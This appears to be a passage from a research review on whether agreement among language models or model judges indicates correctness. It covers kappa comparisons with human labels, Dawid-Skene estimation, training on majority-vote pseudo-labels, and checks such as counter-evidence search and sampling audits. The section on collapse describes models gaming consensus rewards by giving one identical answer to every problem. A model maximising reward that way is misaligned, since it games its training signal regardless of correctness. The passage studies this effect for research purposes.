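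Two researchers independently labelled 100 transcript segments. They agreed on 71, with a kappa of 0.588, which implies that about 30 agreements would be expected by chance, given how often they used each label. They settled the other 29 by discussion, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled the same segments, using the same written rules and 17 worked examples.

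| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Between two models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| Between one model and the settled human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Between the models' majority and the settled human labels | 0.568 |
| Between the two researchers before discussion | 0.588 |

The majority label was no better than Gemini's alone. A newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning scored 0.594, so more reasoning did not close the gap either.

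One reply is that the models may be less noisy than people. Two precise instruments agree better with each other than with an imprecise one, even if both are accurate. The researchers' modest agreement with each other makes this explanation somewhat more plausible, and a rough calculation can test it. If two raters' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their ratings is roughly the product of each rater's correlation with the truth. If we treat kappa as a correlation, agreement of 0.77 between models implies that each correlates with the truth at about 0.88. For the researchers, agreement of 0.588 implies about 0.77. A model and one researcher should then agree at about 0.88 × 0.77, or 0.67, and a model's agreement with the settled labels should be higher still if the discussion corrected any errors.

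The observed values are all lower, so noise in the human labels probably isn't the whole explanation. This evidence is not decisive, because there are only 100 items and the 95 per cent interval for Gemini's agreement with the human labels runs from 0.46 to 0.71.

The direction of the disagreements is stronger evidence against the reply, because random human errors would not produce such a consistent pattern. When the models disagreed with the human label, they most often chose "conceptual gap", whatever the human label was. They gave that label to 61 per cent of the procedural slips, although there were only six such segments. They used "not applicable" for 9 or 10 per cent of the segments, while humans used it for 21 per cent, a statistically significant difference for each model.

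A consistent lean doesn't by itself show who was right, because the researchers could have been too cautious. In at least one case, though, the transcript supports the researchers. The recording cut off while a pupil was still working through a division, so the final answer was missing, but all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

Even if one model is less noisy than one person, a group of people may give better labels than a group of models, because pooling removes random errors but not a shared bias. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of a pool of people and Kohli simulated the ten by drawing labels at random from that same pool.

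### Estimating accuracy from agreement

More accurate judges' votes should count for more, but measuring a judge's accuracy normally requires ground truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown. Dawid and Skene developed the method for medical records, and researchers now use it for labels from crowds of people and from models.

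The method usually starts from the majority label for each item and then alternates between two steps:

1. It treats the current labels as true and estimates how often each judge gives each verdict for each true label.
2. It uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates.

The method repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. A judge that often agrees with the others gets a high estimated accuracy. This works if the judges are conditionally independent given the true answer, because then only the truth could make them agree more often than chance. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) calls that assumption "often overly simplistic".

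Suppose three judges mark 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. Twenty of the wrong answers are long and confidently worded. Judges A and B approve all 20 of these and mark everything else correctly, so each is right on 80 answers. Judge C misjudges a tenth of each kind of answer, so it is right on 90.

A and B always agree, so their verdict is always the majority verdict. The method's first step therefore estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent. C agrees with them on 45 of the right answers, 27 of the short wrong ones and 2 of the long wrong ones, so its estimated accuracy is 74 per cent.

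| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 74% |

In the second step, the method treats two judges as perfect, so C's verdicts don't change the labels. The method stops with 80 correct labels, although C alone would have given 90. More answers of the same kind would not help, because these estimates fit the verdicts perfectly.

Real judges seldom match so exactly, and the loss of accuracy is usually smaller. In Kohli's study, the method was right on 70.7 per cent of MNLI items, against 72.0 per cent for a simple majority vote, but it beat the majority vote by 0.8 percentage points on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items beat the majority vote by at most 0.2 points.

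Later methods try to allow for dependence between judges. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) extends the Dawid-Skene model to groups of strongly correlated classifiers. In the example, treating A and B as one group would stop them from counting twice, but it would leave one group against one judge, with no way to tell from the verdicts which was better.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and other shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. Its method reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent across 12 benchmarks without using ground truth. The method normally assumes that the strongest shared influence is quality. In the example with A, B and C, the strongest influence is the one that makes A and B agree, and it includes their preference for long answers. When the assumption may fail, Zhao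 and colleagues suggest using a small set of items that people have rated.

### What still needs outside labels

A panel can replace repeated runs of one inconsistent judge, because its members' random errors tend to cancel out. It can also dilute a judge's favouritism towards its own outputs, and it protects against choosing a bad judge when the user doesn't know which is best.

Some biases that all the judges share can be removed without human labels. All nine of Kohli's judges favoured whichever response came first, even though the instructions warned against it. A vote would preserve that bias, but showing each pair in both orders exposes it. This kind of test only works for features that shouldn't affect the verdict. It can't show whether the models diagnose conceptual gaps too readily, because someone first has to decide what the right diagnosis is.

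A modest number of human labels can correct a panel's average. Suppose a panel approves 80 per cent of 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 of the 10,000 and approve 70 per cent, while the panel approved 79 per cent of the same 200. The panel's approval rate was 9 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 71 per cent. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model separately, since a judge may overrate one model and underrate another.

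Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the amount of ground truth needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the newest models, because a more capable judge may not exist.

Human labels can also help to choose a voting rule. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used 100 labelled examples from each of eight sets of factual claims to choose between a simple majority and rules designed for particular kinds of shared error. The simple majority won every time, so the labels mainly confirmed that the more elaborate rules were unnecessary.

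Correcting a panel's average does not correct its verdicts on individual items. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a constant bias towards some labels accounted for at most 11 per cent of the panel's squared error, and the rest varied from item to item. A school could therefore use a corrected panel to estimate how many of its pupils have conceptual gaps, but a tutor would still have to check the diagnosis of an individual pupil.

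## Majority answers as training labels and rewards

Developers can also train a model on a majority answer, so that the model gives that answer more often in future. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions, a program gives each response a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded responses more probable. If there is an answer key, the program rewards responses that match it. If there isn't, the majority answer can take its place:

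1. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, with enough randomness for its answers to differ.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, which stands in for ground truth.
3. Every response that ends in the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0. This is a consensus reward.
4. The algorithm updates the model to make the rewarded responses more probable.
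5. The updated model answers the next questions, and the process repeats.

The program checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning earns the full reward if it leads to the popular answer.

If all the votes come from the model being trained, its own habits determine what it learns. Other models can outvote a habitual mistake if they are included in the vote and don't share it.

### Agreement rises either way

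He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what one round of training does to the answers to a single question. In the idealized case, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor:

odds after training = odds before × e^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor. A real update moves the model only part of the way toward this result.

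Suppose a model is training on two problems, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. On an algebra problem, 60 per cent of its samples are right. On a geometry problem, 40 per cent are right, 45 per cent share one wrong answer, and the rest are spread across other wrong answers.

| Rounds of training | Algebra: right (majority) | Geometry: shared wrong answer (majority) | Geometry: right |
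|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 86% | 77% | 17% |
| 3 | 92% | 87% | 10% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 3% |

Disagreement almost disappears on both problems. The majority's average share rises from 52.5 to 97 per cent, while average accuracy stays at about 50 per cent. Someone who saw only the votes would think both problems were going equally well.

He and colleagues prove that the initial majority answer becomes the model's only answer if it stays in the majority and every update raises its share. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. The model's most probable answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three problems.

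In the geometry problem, the right answer is close enough in probability to the leading wrong answer to win a vote by chance. With 64 samples, it would win the first vote about a third of the time, and training would then strengthen it. With 1,000 samples, it would win only about 4 per cent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by variation between votes from errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the first kind. The second kind generally can't be identified without outside information.

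### Test-Time Reinforcement Learning

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the test questions themselves and called it Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. Their method used the questions but not the answer key, which would have been cheating. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses to determine the pseudo-label and trained on 32 of them. The table shows accuracy before and after training for four of their models. AMC is another mathematics competition.

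| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions. Each GPQA question has only four options, so wrong answers are more likely to match, though the models may also have known too little science for their votes to be useful.

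Some models became more accurate than their own initial majority answers. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of its majority answers before training. This would be impossible if the model learned each question separately, but it uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can change its answers to others. When He and colleagues trained a model on any one of six problems for which the best-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it still began to answer two other problems correctly.

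The improvement that carries over may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36 per cent of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71 per cent of them, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) notes that up to about 40 per cent of this model's MATH-500 responses end in repetition, which can prevent it from giving a final answer. Learning to finish a response without repeating itself would raise its score on almost any test.

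### Wrong labels and correct penalties

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation for why the method works on hard tests, where the majority answer is often wrong. If the pseudo-label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. They call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, 92 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rewards were correct even though only 37 per cent of its pseudo-labels were. This happened because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that few matched the label.

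The 92 per cent is less impressive given that the model began with an accuracy of about 13 per cent. Giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87 per cent of the time and taught the model nothing. The responses rewarded with a 1 matter more, and when the label is wrong, all of those responses are wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of responses to a problem are right, 15 per cent share one wrong answer and 80 per cent are scattered. Four fifths of the rewards are then correct, but training still favours the shared wrong answer over the right one.

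Lucky hits also become rarer as wrong answers converge. In the geometry problem, only the 15 per cent of responses with scattered answers receive the correct reward.

### Collapse into one answer

Training a model on its own majority answers can fail more severely than it does on the geometry problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on others. At first it improved about as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers. When it trained on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 harder problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the copy kept improving. Its accuracy also collapsed when it trained on the easier MATH problems for more than two passes through the data.

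After the collapse, the model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, whether or not the answer is correct, because when all the samples for a problem give the same answer, they all match the majority.

He et al. found the same rise and fall across five rewards that depend only on a model's own outputs, including majority voting. Adjusting the training settings mostly changed when the decline began. Even with the most stable settings, their small Qwen3 model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Over 600 updates, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more, which helps explain why Test-Time Reinforcement Learning can work on small tests.

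Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size with a mathematical model in which problems share parameters. A change that makes one answer more likely on many problems can reinforce itself across all of them. When the same paper removed the shared direction of change from a small transformer, the collapse disappeared, and restoring it brought the collapse back. (This is Peize Ding, not the author of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*)

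He and colleagues regard the eventual collapse as a fundamental limit, but it may not affect every model. One of their own models had already learned from worked solutions, and more than 80 per cent of its rewards stayed correct throughout the run. Peize Ding's simulations also showed no collapse in models that were confident from the start.

A change in the model's general behaviour isn't a dependable warning either. KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Shafayat and colleagues saw it rise suddenly just as accuracy fell. But in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model trained on majority votes reached high agreement and near-zero accuracy while its KL divergence stayed low.

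### How much the labels contribute

If a model can improve while training on wrong answers, its improvement doesn't show that the majority was right. He et al. chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but the model had still improved on two separate mathematics tests.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely by replacing correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 with each reward.

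| What earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer, on problems where the majority was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of responses) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Majority labels raised the score 5.7 points more than random rewards did, and correct answers raised it 7.7 points more. The majority labels therefore seem to have helped, but much less than a comparison with the untrained model would suggest.

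These results depend heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that useless rewards nearly always failed to help models outside the Qwen family, and that two OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards were based on correct answers. In their tests, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning also worked on Qwen models but often not on others. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, although the two groups used different settings.

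Researchers disagree about why random rewards help Qwen:

- **Existing habits.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it can't run, and its answers are right 61 per cent of the time when it does this and 28 per cent when it doesn't. Training with random rewards or with rewards for wrong answers made the habit more common. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the model, which can amplify behaviour that was already common.
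- **Memorized tests.** According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from their first 60 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used fresh arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement.
- **General ability.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to guide learning and reports gains in other model families too, which it links to how strong the model is.

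*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open. Prompting is also a simpler explanation for part of the gain. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent on MATH-500 without any training. This gain is larger than the one from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat improvements that need no training.

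The best evidence that majority labels teach a model something would therefore be a larger gain than random rewards produce, on new problems and in more than one model family. On AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of the models Shao and colleagues used, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Votes from several model families

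Votes from other models can correct some labels. Suppose two more models attempt the geometry problem. One gives the right answer 55 per cent of the time and the popular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. For the other, the figures are 50 and 25 per cent. When all three models' samples count equally, 48 per cent are right and 30 per cent share the wrong answer, so training now strengthens the right answer. If the other two models were as prone to the mistake as the first, pooling their answers would change nothing. In Liu's results on AIME 2024, a mixed panel chose better answers than self-consistency did, which suggests that pooling can give better labels in mathematics.

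Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, trained four models from different developers this way. The models answered 700 unlabelled mathematics problems, voted on a common pseudo-label for each, and trained on those labels. The table compares the results with training each model on its own votes. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

| | Before training | Own votes | Four models' votes |
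|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| InternLM3-8B | 34.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| Majority vote of all four | 48.7% | 48.1% | 50.9% |

Training on the group's majority votes improved each model's accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points more than training on its own votes did. It also raised the accuracy of the four models' majority vote, which training each model on its own votes had slightly lowered.

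Yuan and colleagues present their method as a solution to collapse, but this comparison can't show whether it prevents collapse, because the models trained on their own votes didn't collapse either. In their theoretical argument, they also assume that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero, because the models come from different companies. That assumption is doubtful, since models from rival companies often make the same errors.

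Using models from other families would probably delay a collapse rather than rule it out. To take over, one answer would have to win the vote across several models, which is harder than winning within one. But all four models train on the same labels, so they will tend to lose the differences that made their votes useful. If they all gave the same answer to every problem, they would all earn the full reward.

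Yuan and colleagues' method of weighting votes could help a collapse spread. They multiply each model's votes by its self-consistency, the share of its samples that give its most common answer. A model that always gives the same answer has a self-consistency of 1, so its answer scores 1. Suppose the other three models each give the right answer most often, but in only 40 per cent of samples. Each adds 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the right answer scores only 0.48 and loses to the collapsed model's answer. The weighting was reasonable at the start of training, when self-consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.89 or more in all four models, but training on consensus can weaken that relationship.

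A fair test would run single-model and multi-model voting well past the point where the single model collapses, because short runs can look stable even without an outside model. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model trained on two combined rewards from its own outputs, with a limit on certain updates, kept pace with training on correct answers for all 340 updates. The most stable runs by He and colleagues lasted about three times as long before they collapsed.

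### Comparing the safeguards

A confidence threshold limits training to questions where a large share of the model's samples agree. A threshold of 50 per cent would accept the algebra problem and reject the geometry problem. It must be applied before any training on the geometry problem, because a single round would raise the share of samples giving the wrong answer to 62 per cent, enough to pass. No threshold excludes a misconception that nearly all the samples share.

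Shafayat and colleagues tried something similar by keeping only the third of DAPO problems with the strongest majorities. Accuracy kept improving through three passes and reached about the same level as training on correct answers to the full collection. They say in one place that this prevents the collapse and in another that it delays it, but the experiment only supports the claim that it delays it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and adds penalties for answers that seem unlikely. Wang and colleagues instead make smaller updates when a different sample might have changed the vote. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it isn't meant to correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

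Fixed labels deal with collapse more directly. Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's majority answer to each problem and trained on those answers. Performance was similar and training was much more stable, because the model could no longer earn rewards by changing the labels. If it gave the same answer to every problem, that answer would not match most of the labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gets part of this benefit by separating the source of the reward from the model's current state and by comparing answers to reworded questions.

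A fixed panel of other companies' models can also supply the labels, and should make fewer mistakes than the original model alone. But the labels don't change, so if the panel unanimously gives the same wrong answer on 5 per cent of questions, every pass through the data rewards those answers again.

Early stopping needs some correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same time, so the small set was enough to avoid the collapse. It is too small to detect slight declines, because accuracy measured on 174 problems has a standard error of up to about 4 percentage points. A separate paper by He and colleagues proposes using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers, and they say that this needs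 no ground truth. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of rewards are correct, and measuring that requires the answer key.

If a small verified set is a random sample of the training questions, the developer can also use it to estimate how often the pseudo-labels are wrong at each level of agreement. These error rates can help the developer choose a threshold or judge whether a panel's labels are better than the model's own. For example, if 20 of 100 checked labels with over 90 per cent agreement are wrong, raising the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent would still leave about 20 per cent of the accepted labels wrong. The developer would still not know which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

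## Testing a particular agreement

Votes alone can't show which agreed answers are wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* includes two medical exam questions that were each answered eight times. On the first, all eight answers said that an antibody called IgA stops bacteria from sticking to mucous membranes, which is correct. The second was about the cause of pneumonia in a patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke. All eight answers named the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, but the answer key gives *Staphylococcus aureus*. Both votes were unanimous, so a rule based only on votes must accept both answers or reject both.

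Votes alone can't establish whether a particular agreement is correct, even when they include votes on many other questions. Suppose five models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and all answer "yes" to question 17. The same 5,000 votes could occur if "yes" is correct or if the models share a mistake about that one question. Any method for telling these cases apart must use something besides the votes, such as an answer key, an assumption that errors are independent or, for the "surprisingly popular" rule, the models' predictions of how others will vote.

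A test therefore has to add new information. By Schupbach's criterion, that information should be likely to change the models' answer if a particular rival explanation for their agreement is true, so the choice of test depends on the explanation being checked.

### A new wording or language

Rewording a question can show that the models were not responding to its form, such as the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

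Rewording can also reveal a memorized answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) had groups of model agents discuss the Wason task, a well-known logic puzzle. When he changed the puzzle so that the memorized answer no longer applied, groups of models in reasoning mode still agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

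But rewording a question won't expose a model's mistake about the subject itself. The people who collected Ding's main data wrote their own prompts, and gpt-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who asked on 28 per cent of the science questions they gave it. Typically, two or three people asked each question.

Two wordings of a question can also produce the same answer before a model has settled on one. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes stopping models partway through their reasoning and asking for the answer in two ways. The two replies matched 45 per cent of the time near the start of the reasoning and 87 per cent near the end. Where repeated queries had agreed on a wrong answer, annotators judged that the model had settled on it in only a quarter of cases. The test is therefore more informative if the model finishes its reasoning first.

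Asking the same question in another language can rule out an error that is common only in, say, English text. This test misleads if the error is common in both languages, because the model will then give the same wrong answer in both. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids rewarding such agreement by counting only the claims a model judges correctly in English and measuring how many it still judges correctly in translation. This method requires an answer key, which a user with a single doubtful answer doesn't have.

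A different answer in another language doesn't prove that the first was wrong either. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested models on 10,000 facts about countries, in 13 languages, and found that they often failed to recall in one language what they knew in another. *SWORD* (2026) reports that models agreed closely about distorted facts in English, but that Llama 3.1 agreed much less with the others in every other language tested, especially Korean and Japanese. If Llama is weaker in Korean, its disagreement there is little evidence about whether the English answer is true.

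### A different model

Asking another model can rule out an error peculiar to the first one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 responses. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6 per cent of such errors by Qwen2.5-14B. The true overlap may be higher, because Llama could have made the same mistake in only some of its responses. Looking for disagreement among the first model's own responses was no better, or only slightly better, than guessing at detecting these errors.

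The second model is a poor test if it learned the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, which might suggest that a small model is the better check.

But small models make many mistakes of their own. Suppose a leading model is right on 92 per cent of two-option questions, a small one is right on 66 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 37 per cent of questions, but the leading model will be wrong in only one in seven of those. When they agree, the chance that the leading model is right rises from 92 to about 96 per cent.

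A difference in design or data between models makes their agreement stronger evidence only if the difference bears on the suspected error. For example, a model that reads bytes is a good check on another model's letter count, but not on whether that model is repeating a popular myth.

### Retrieved evidence

Checking claims against documents can expose a falsehood that all the models have learned, provided the documents don't repeat it. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models from different developers judge short factual claims. Without references, all three models accepted the same 20 per cent or so of the claims in which the researchers had altered a number. With trusted references, no such claim was accepted by all three. Consulting the references only when the models disagreed would have missed these errors, because the models agreed on them.

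Ordinary searches are less reliable than trusted references. For a set of false scientific claims, a simple keyword search found relevant evidence at most 44 per cent of the time. With the search results, the majority accepted fewer false claims (2.1 per cent, down from 21.1) but also fewer true ones (32.6 per cent, down from 59.5). Much of the improvement therefore came from rejecting more claims, whether true or false.

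Even good references can distract a model from an obvious error. The majority wrongly accepted 1.3 per cent of self-contradictory claims when the models had no references and 13.8 per cent when they had them. The references changed the models' task to checking whether the claim matched the reference, which may have made them overlook the contradiction.

### Searching for evidence against the answer

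In October 2026, *Unanimously Wrong* tested whether unanimous medical answers survive a deliberate search for evidence against them. The eight voters were all samples from one model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiment, so their unanimity was self-consistency rather than agreement among different models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight agreed immediately on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4 per cent) were wrong. On two other medical sets, the error rates for unanimous answers were 17.7 and 22.3 per cent.

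For each unanimous answer, the model wrote two to four search queries intended to challenge it. A search program retrieved up to eight documents, and the model answered the question eight more times with access to them. An answer counted as changed if it no longer had a majority. Across the three sets, 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of right ones.

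The model might have changed its answers simply because someone questioned them. The researchers tested this on MedQA by varying the instruction and the documents separately.

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-examine the answer critically | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Re-examine the answer critically | None | 0% | 0% |
| Re-examine the answer critically | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
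| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents therefore caused most of the changes. Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 54.2 per cent of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3 per cent of its right ones.

Most wrong answers survive the test, so surviving it doesn't make an answer much more likely to be right. Suppose that 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence changes 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 4 per cent of the right ones. The test flags about 61 answers, of which 27 are wrong. Of the 939 answers that didn't change, 107 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 13.4 per cent to about 11 per cent. By Bayes' rule, surviving the test multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.96/0.80, or 1.2.

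The test is more useful for deciding which answers a doctor should check first. Checking the 61 flagged answers would find 27 errors, while checking 61 at random would find about eight. A flagged answer still needs checking because its replacement may be wrong too.

The test probably misses so many errors partly because the same model writes the queries and reads the documents. If it fails to identify a detail as important, it may neither search for that detail nor pick it out in the results. A panel of different models might do better, but *Unanimously Wrong* did not test one.

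### Derivations, outcomes and direct checks

Checking a derivation step by step can rule out a careless slip or an answer recalled without reasoning. The derivation still misleads when every step is correct but the starting assumption is wrong, as in the particle accelerator problem. It can also be incomplete. On one of Liu's chemistry questions, four models identified the right compound but all omitted the same details of its three-dimensional structure, which the answer key required.

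Models often miss omissions when they check a derivation. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), they detected 31 per cent of missing steps with a general prompt and 79 per cent with one that listed the types of error to look for. With either prompt, they also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of sound derivations. Models also check their own work poorly. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though they weren't told which model had given each answer.

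Asking the models about an event that happens after their training data was collected can rule out copying, because nobody could have written down the outcome yet. The models must answer before the event or without access to news about it. One correct forecast may be luck, and even five correct forecasts out of five, for events with even odds, would happen by chance once in 32 times.

Direct verification means measuring the thing itself, reading the original document or running the program. It can rule out any kind of shared error because it doesn't depend on why the models agreed. But instruments and records can be faulty, and the agreed answer can influence the person checking it. *Unanimously Wrong* cites a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. A checker should therefore reach a conclusion before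 seeing the models' answer.

The verified answer should then replace the consensus instead of counting as one more vote. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) modelled 16 copies of a record, 14 of them wrong. The copies are continually rewritten to match the majority of three randomly chosen copies. Correcting one randomly chosen copy at a time would take 23 corrections to give the right value a 95 per cent chance of eventually prevailing. Reading the true value once and writing it to all 16 copies would make them all correct immediately.

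### Auditing a class of answers

Someone with thousands of answers that the models agree on can't verify each one, but can estimate how many are wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose they check 100 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 3 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 per cent. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 per cent.

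More generally, if a sample of n answers contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so it takes about 300 error-free answers to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the checker finds one error in 100 answers, the limit rises to about 4.7 per cent. *Unanimously Wrong* uses the same binomial calculation to decide which answers its system may give without referring them to a doctor.

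The result applies only to answers from the same models, to the same kinds of question, and with the same level of agreement as those in the checker's sample. Zhou and Lin's panel accepted 1.3 per cent of false claims that contradicted themselves, but 42.9 per cent of false claims that contained altered numbers.

A broad class can also hide a small group of answers that are nearly all wrong. Suppose that 2 per cent of a hospital's agreed answers concern drug doses for children, and that these are all wrong and the rest are right. A random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 13 per cent of the time. It would then be true to conclude that fewer than 3 per cent of the answers are wrong, but dangerous to rely on that figure for a child's dose.

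Groups of questions whose error rates may differ are worth auditing separately. In *Unanimously Wrong*, 26 per cent of the unanimous answers in emergency medicine were wrong, compared with 11 per cent in neurology, although these figures come from only 42 and 37 questions.

### Three agreed answers

An arithmetic answer can be tested by putting it back into the problem. Suppose a shirt costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount, and five models give £96 as the original price. If that answer is wrong, the likely cause is that 20 per cent was calculated from the sale price instead of the original price. Checking the multiplication would not reveal this mistake, because £80 plus 20 per cent is £96. But 20 per cent off £96 is £76.80, not £80, so the answer is wrong. The original price was £100, which can be worked out without asking another model.

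**History.** Five models agree that Marie Antoinette said "Let them eat cake" when told that the people had no bread. The rival explanation for their agreement is that later writers repeated the story without evidence. Rewording the question won't help, and another model was probably trained on the same story. A web search may find hundreds of pages that repeat it, but pages that copied one another count as one source. A better test is to look for the earliest version. Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story about an unnamed princess in memoirs he wrote in the 1760s, when Marie Antoinette was still a child in Austria. The story is therefore very unlikely to have begun with her, though she could still have said the words.

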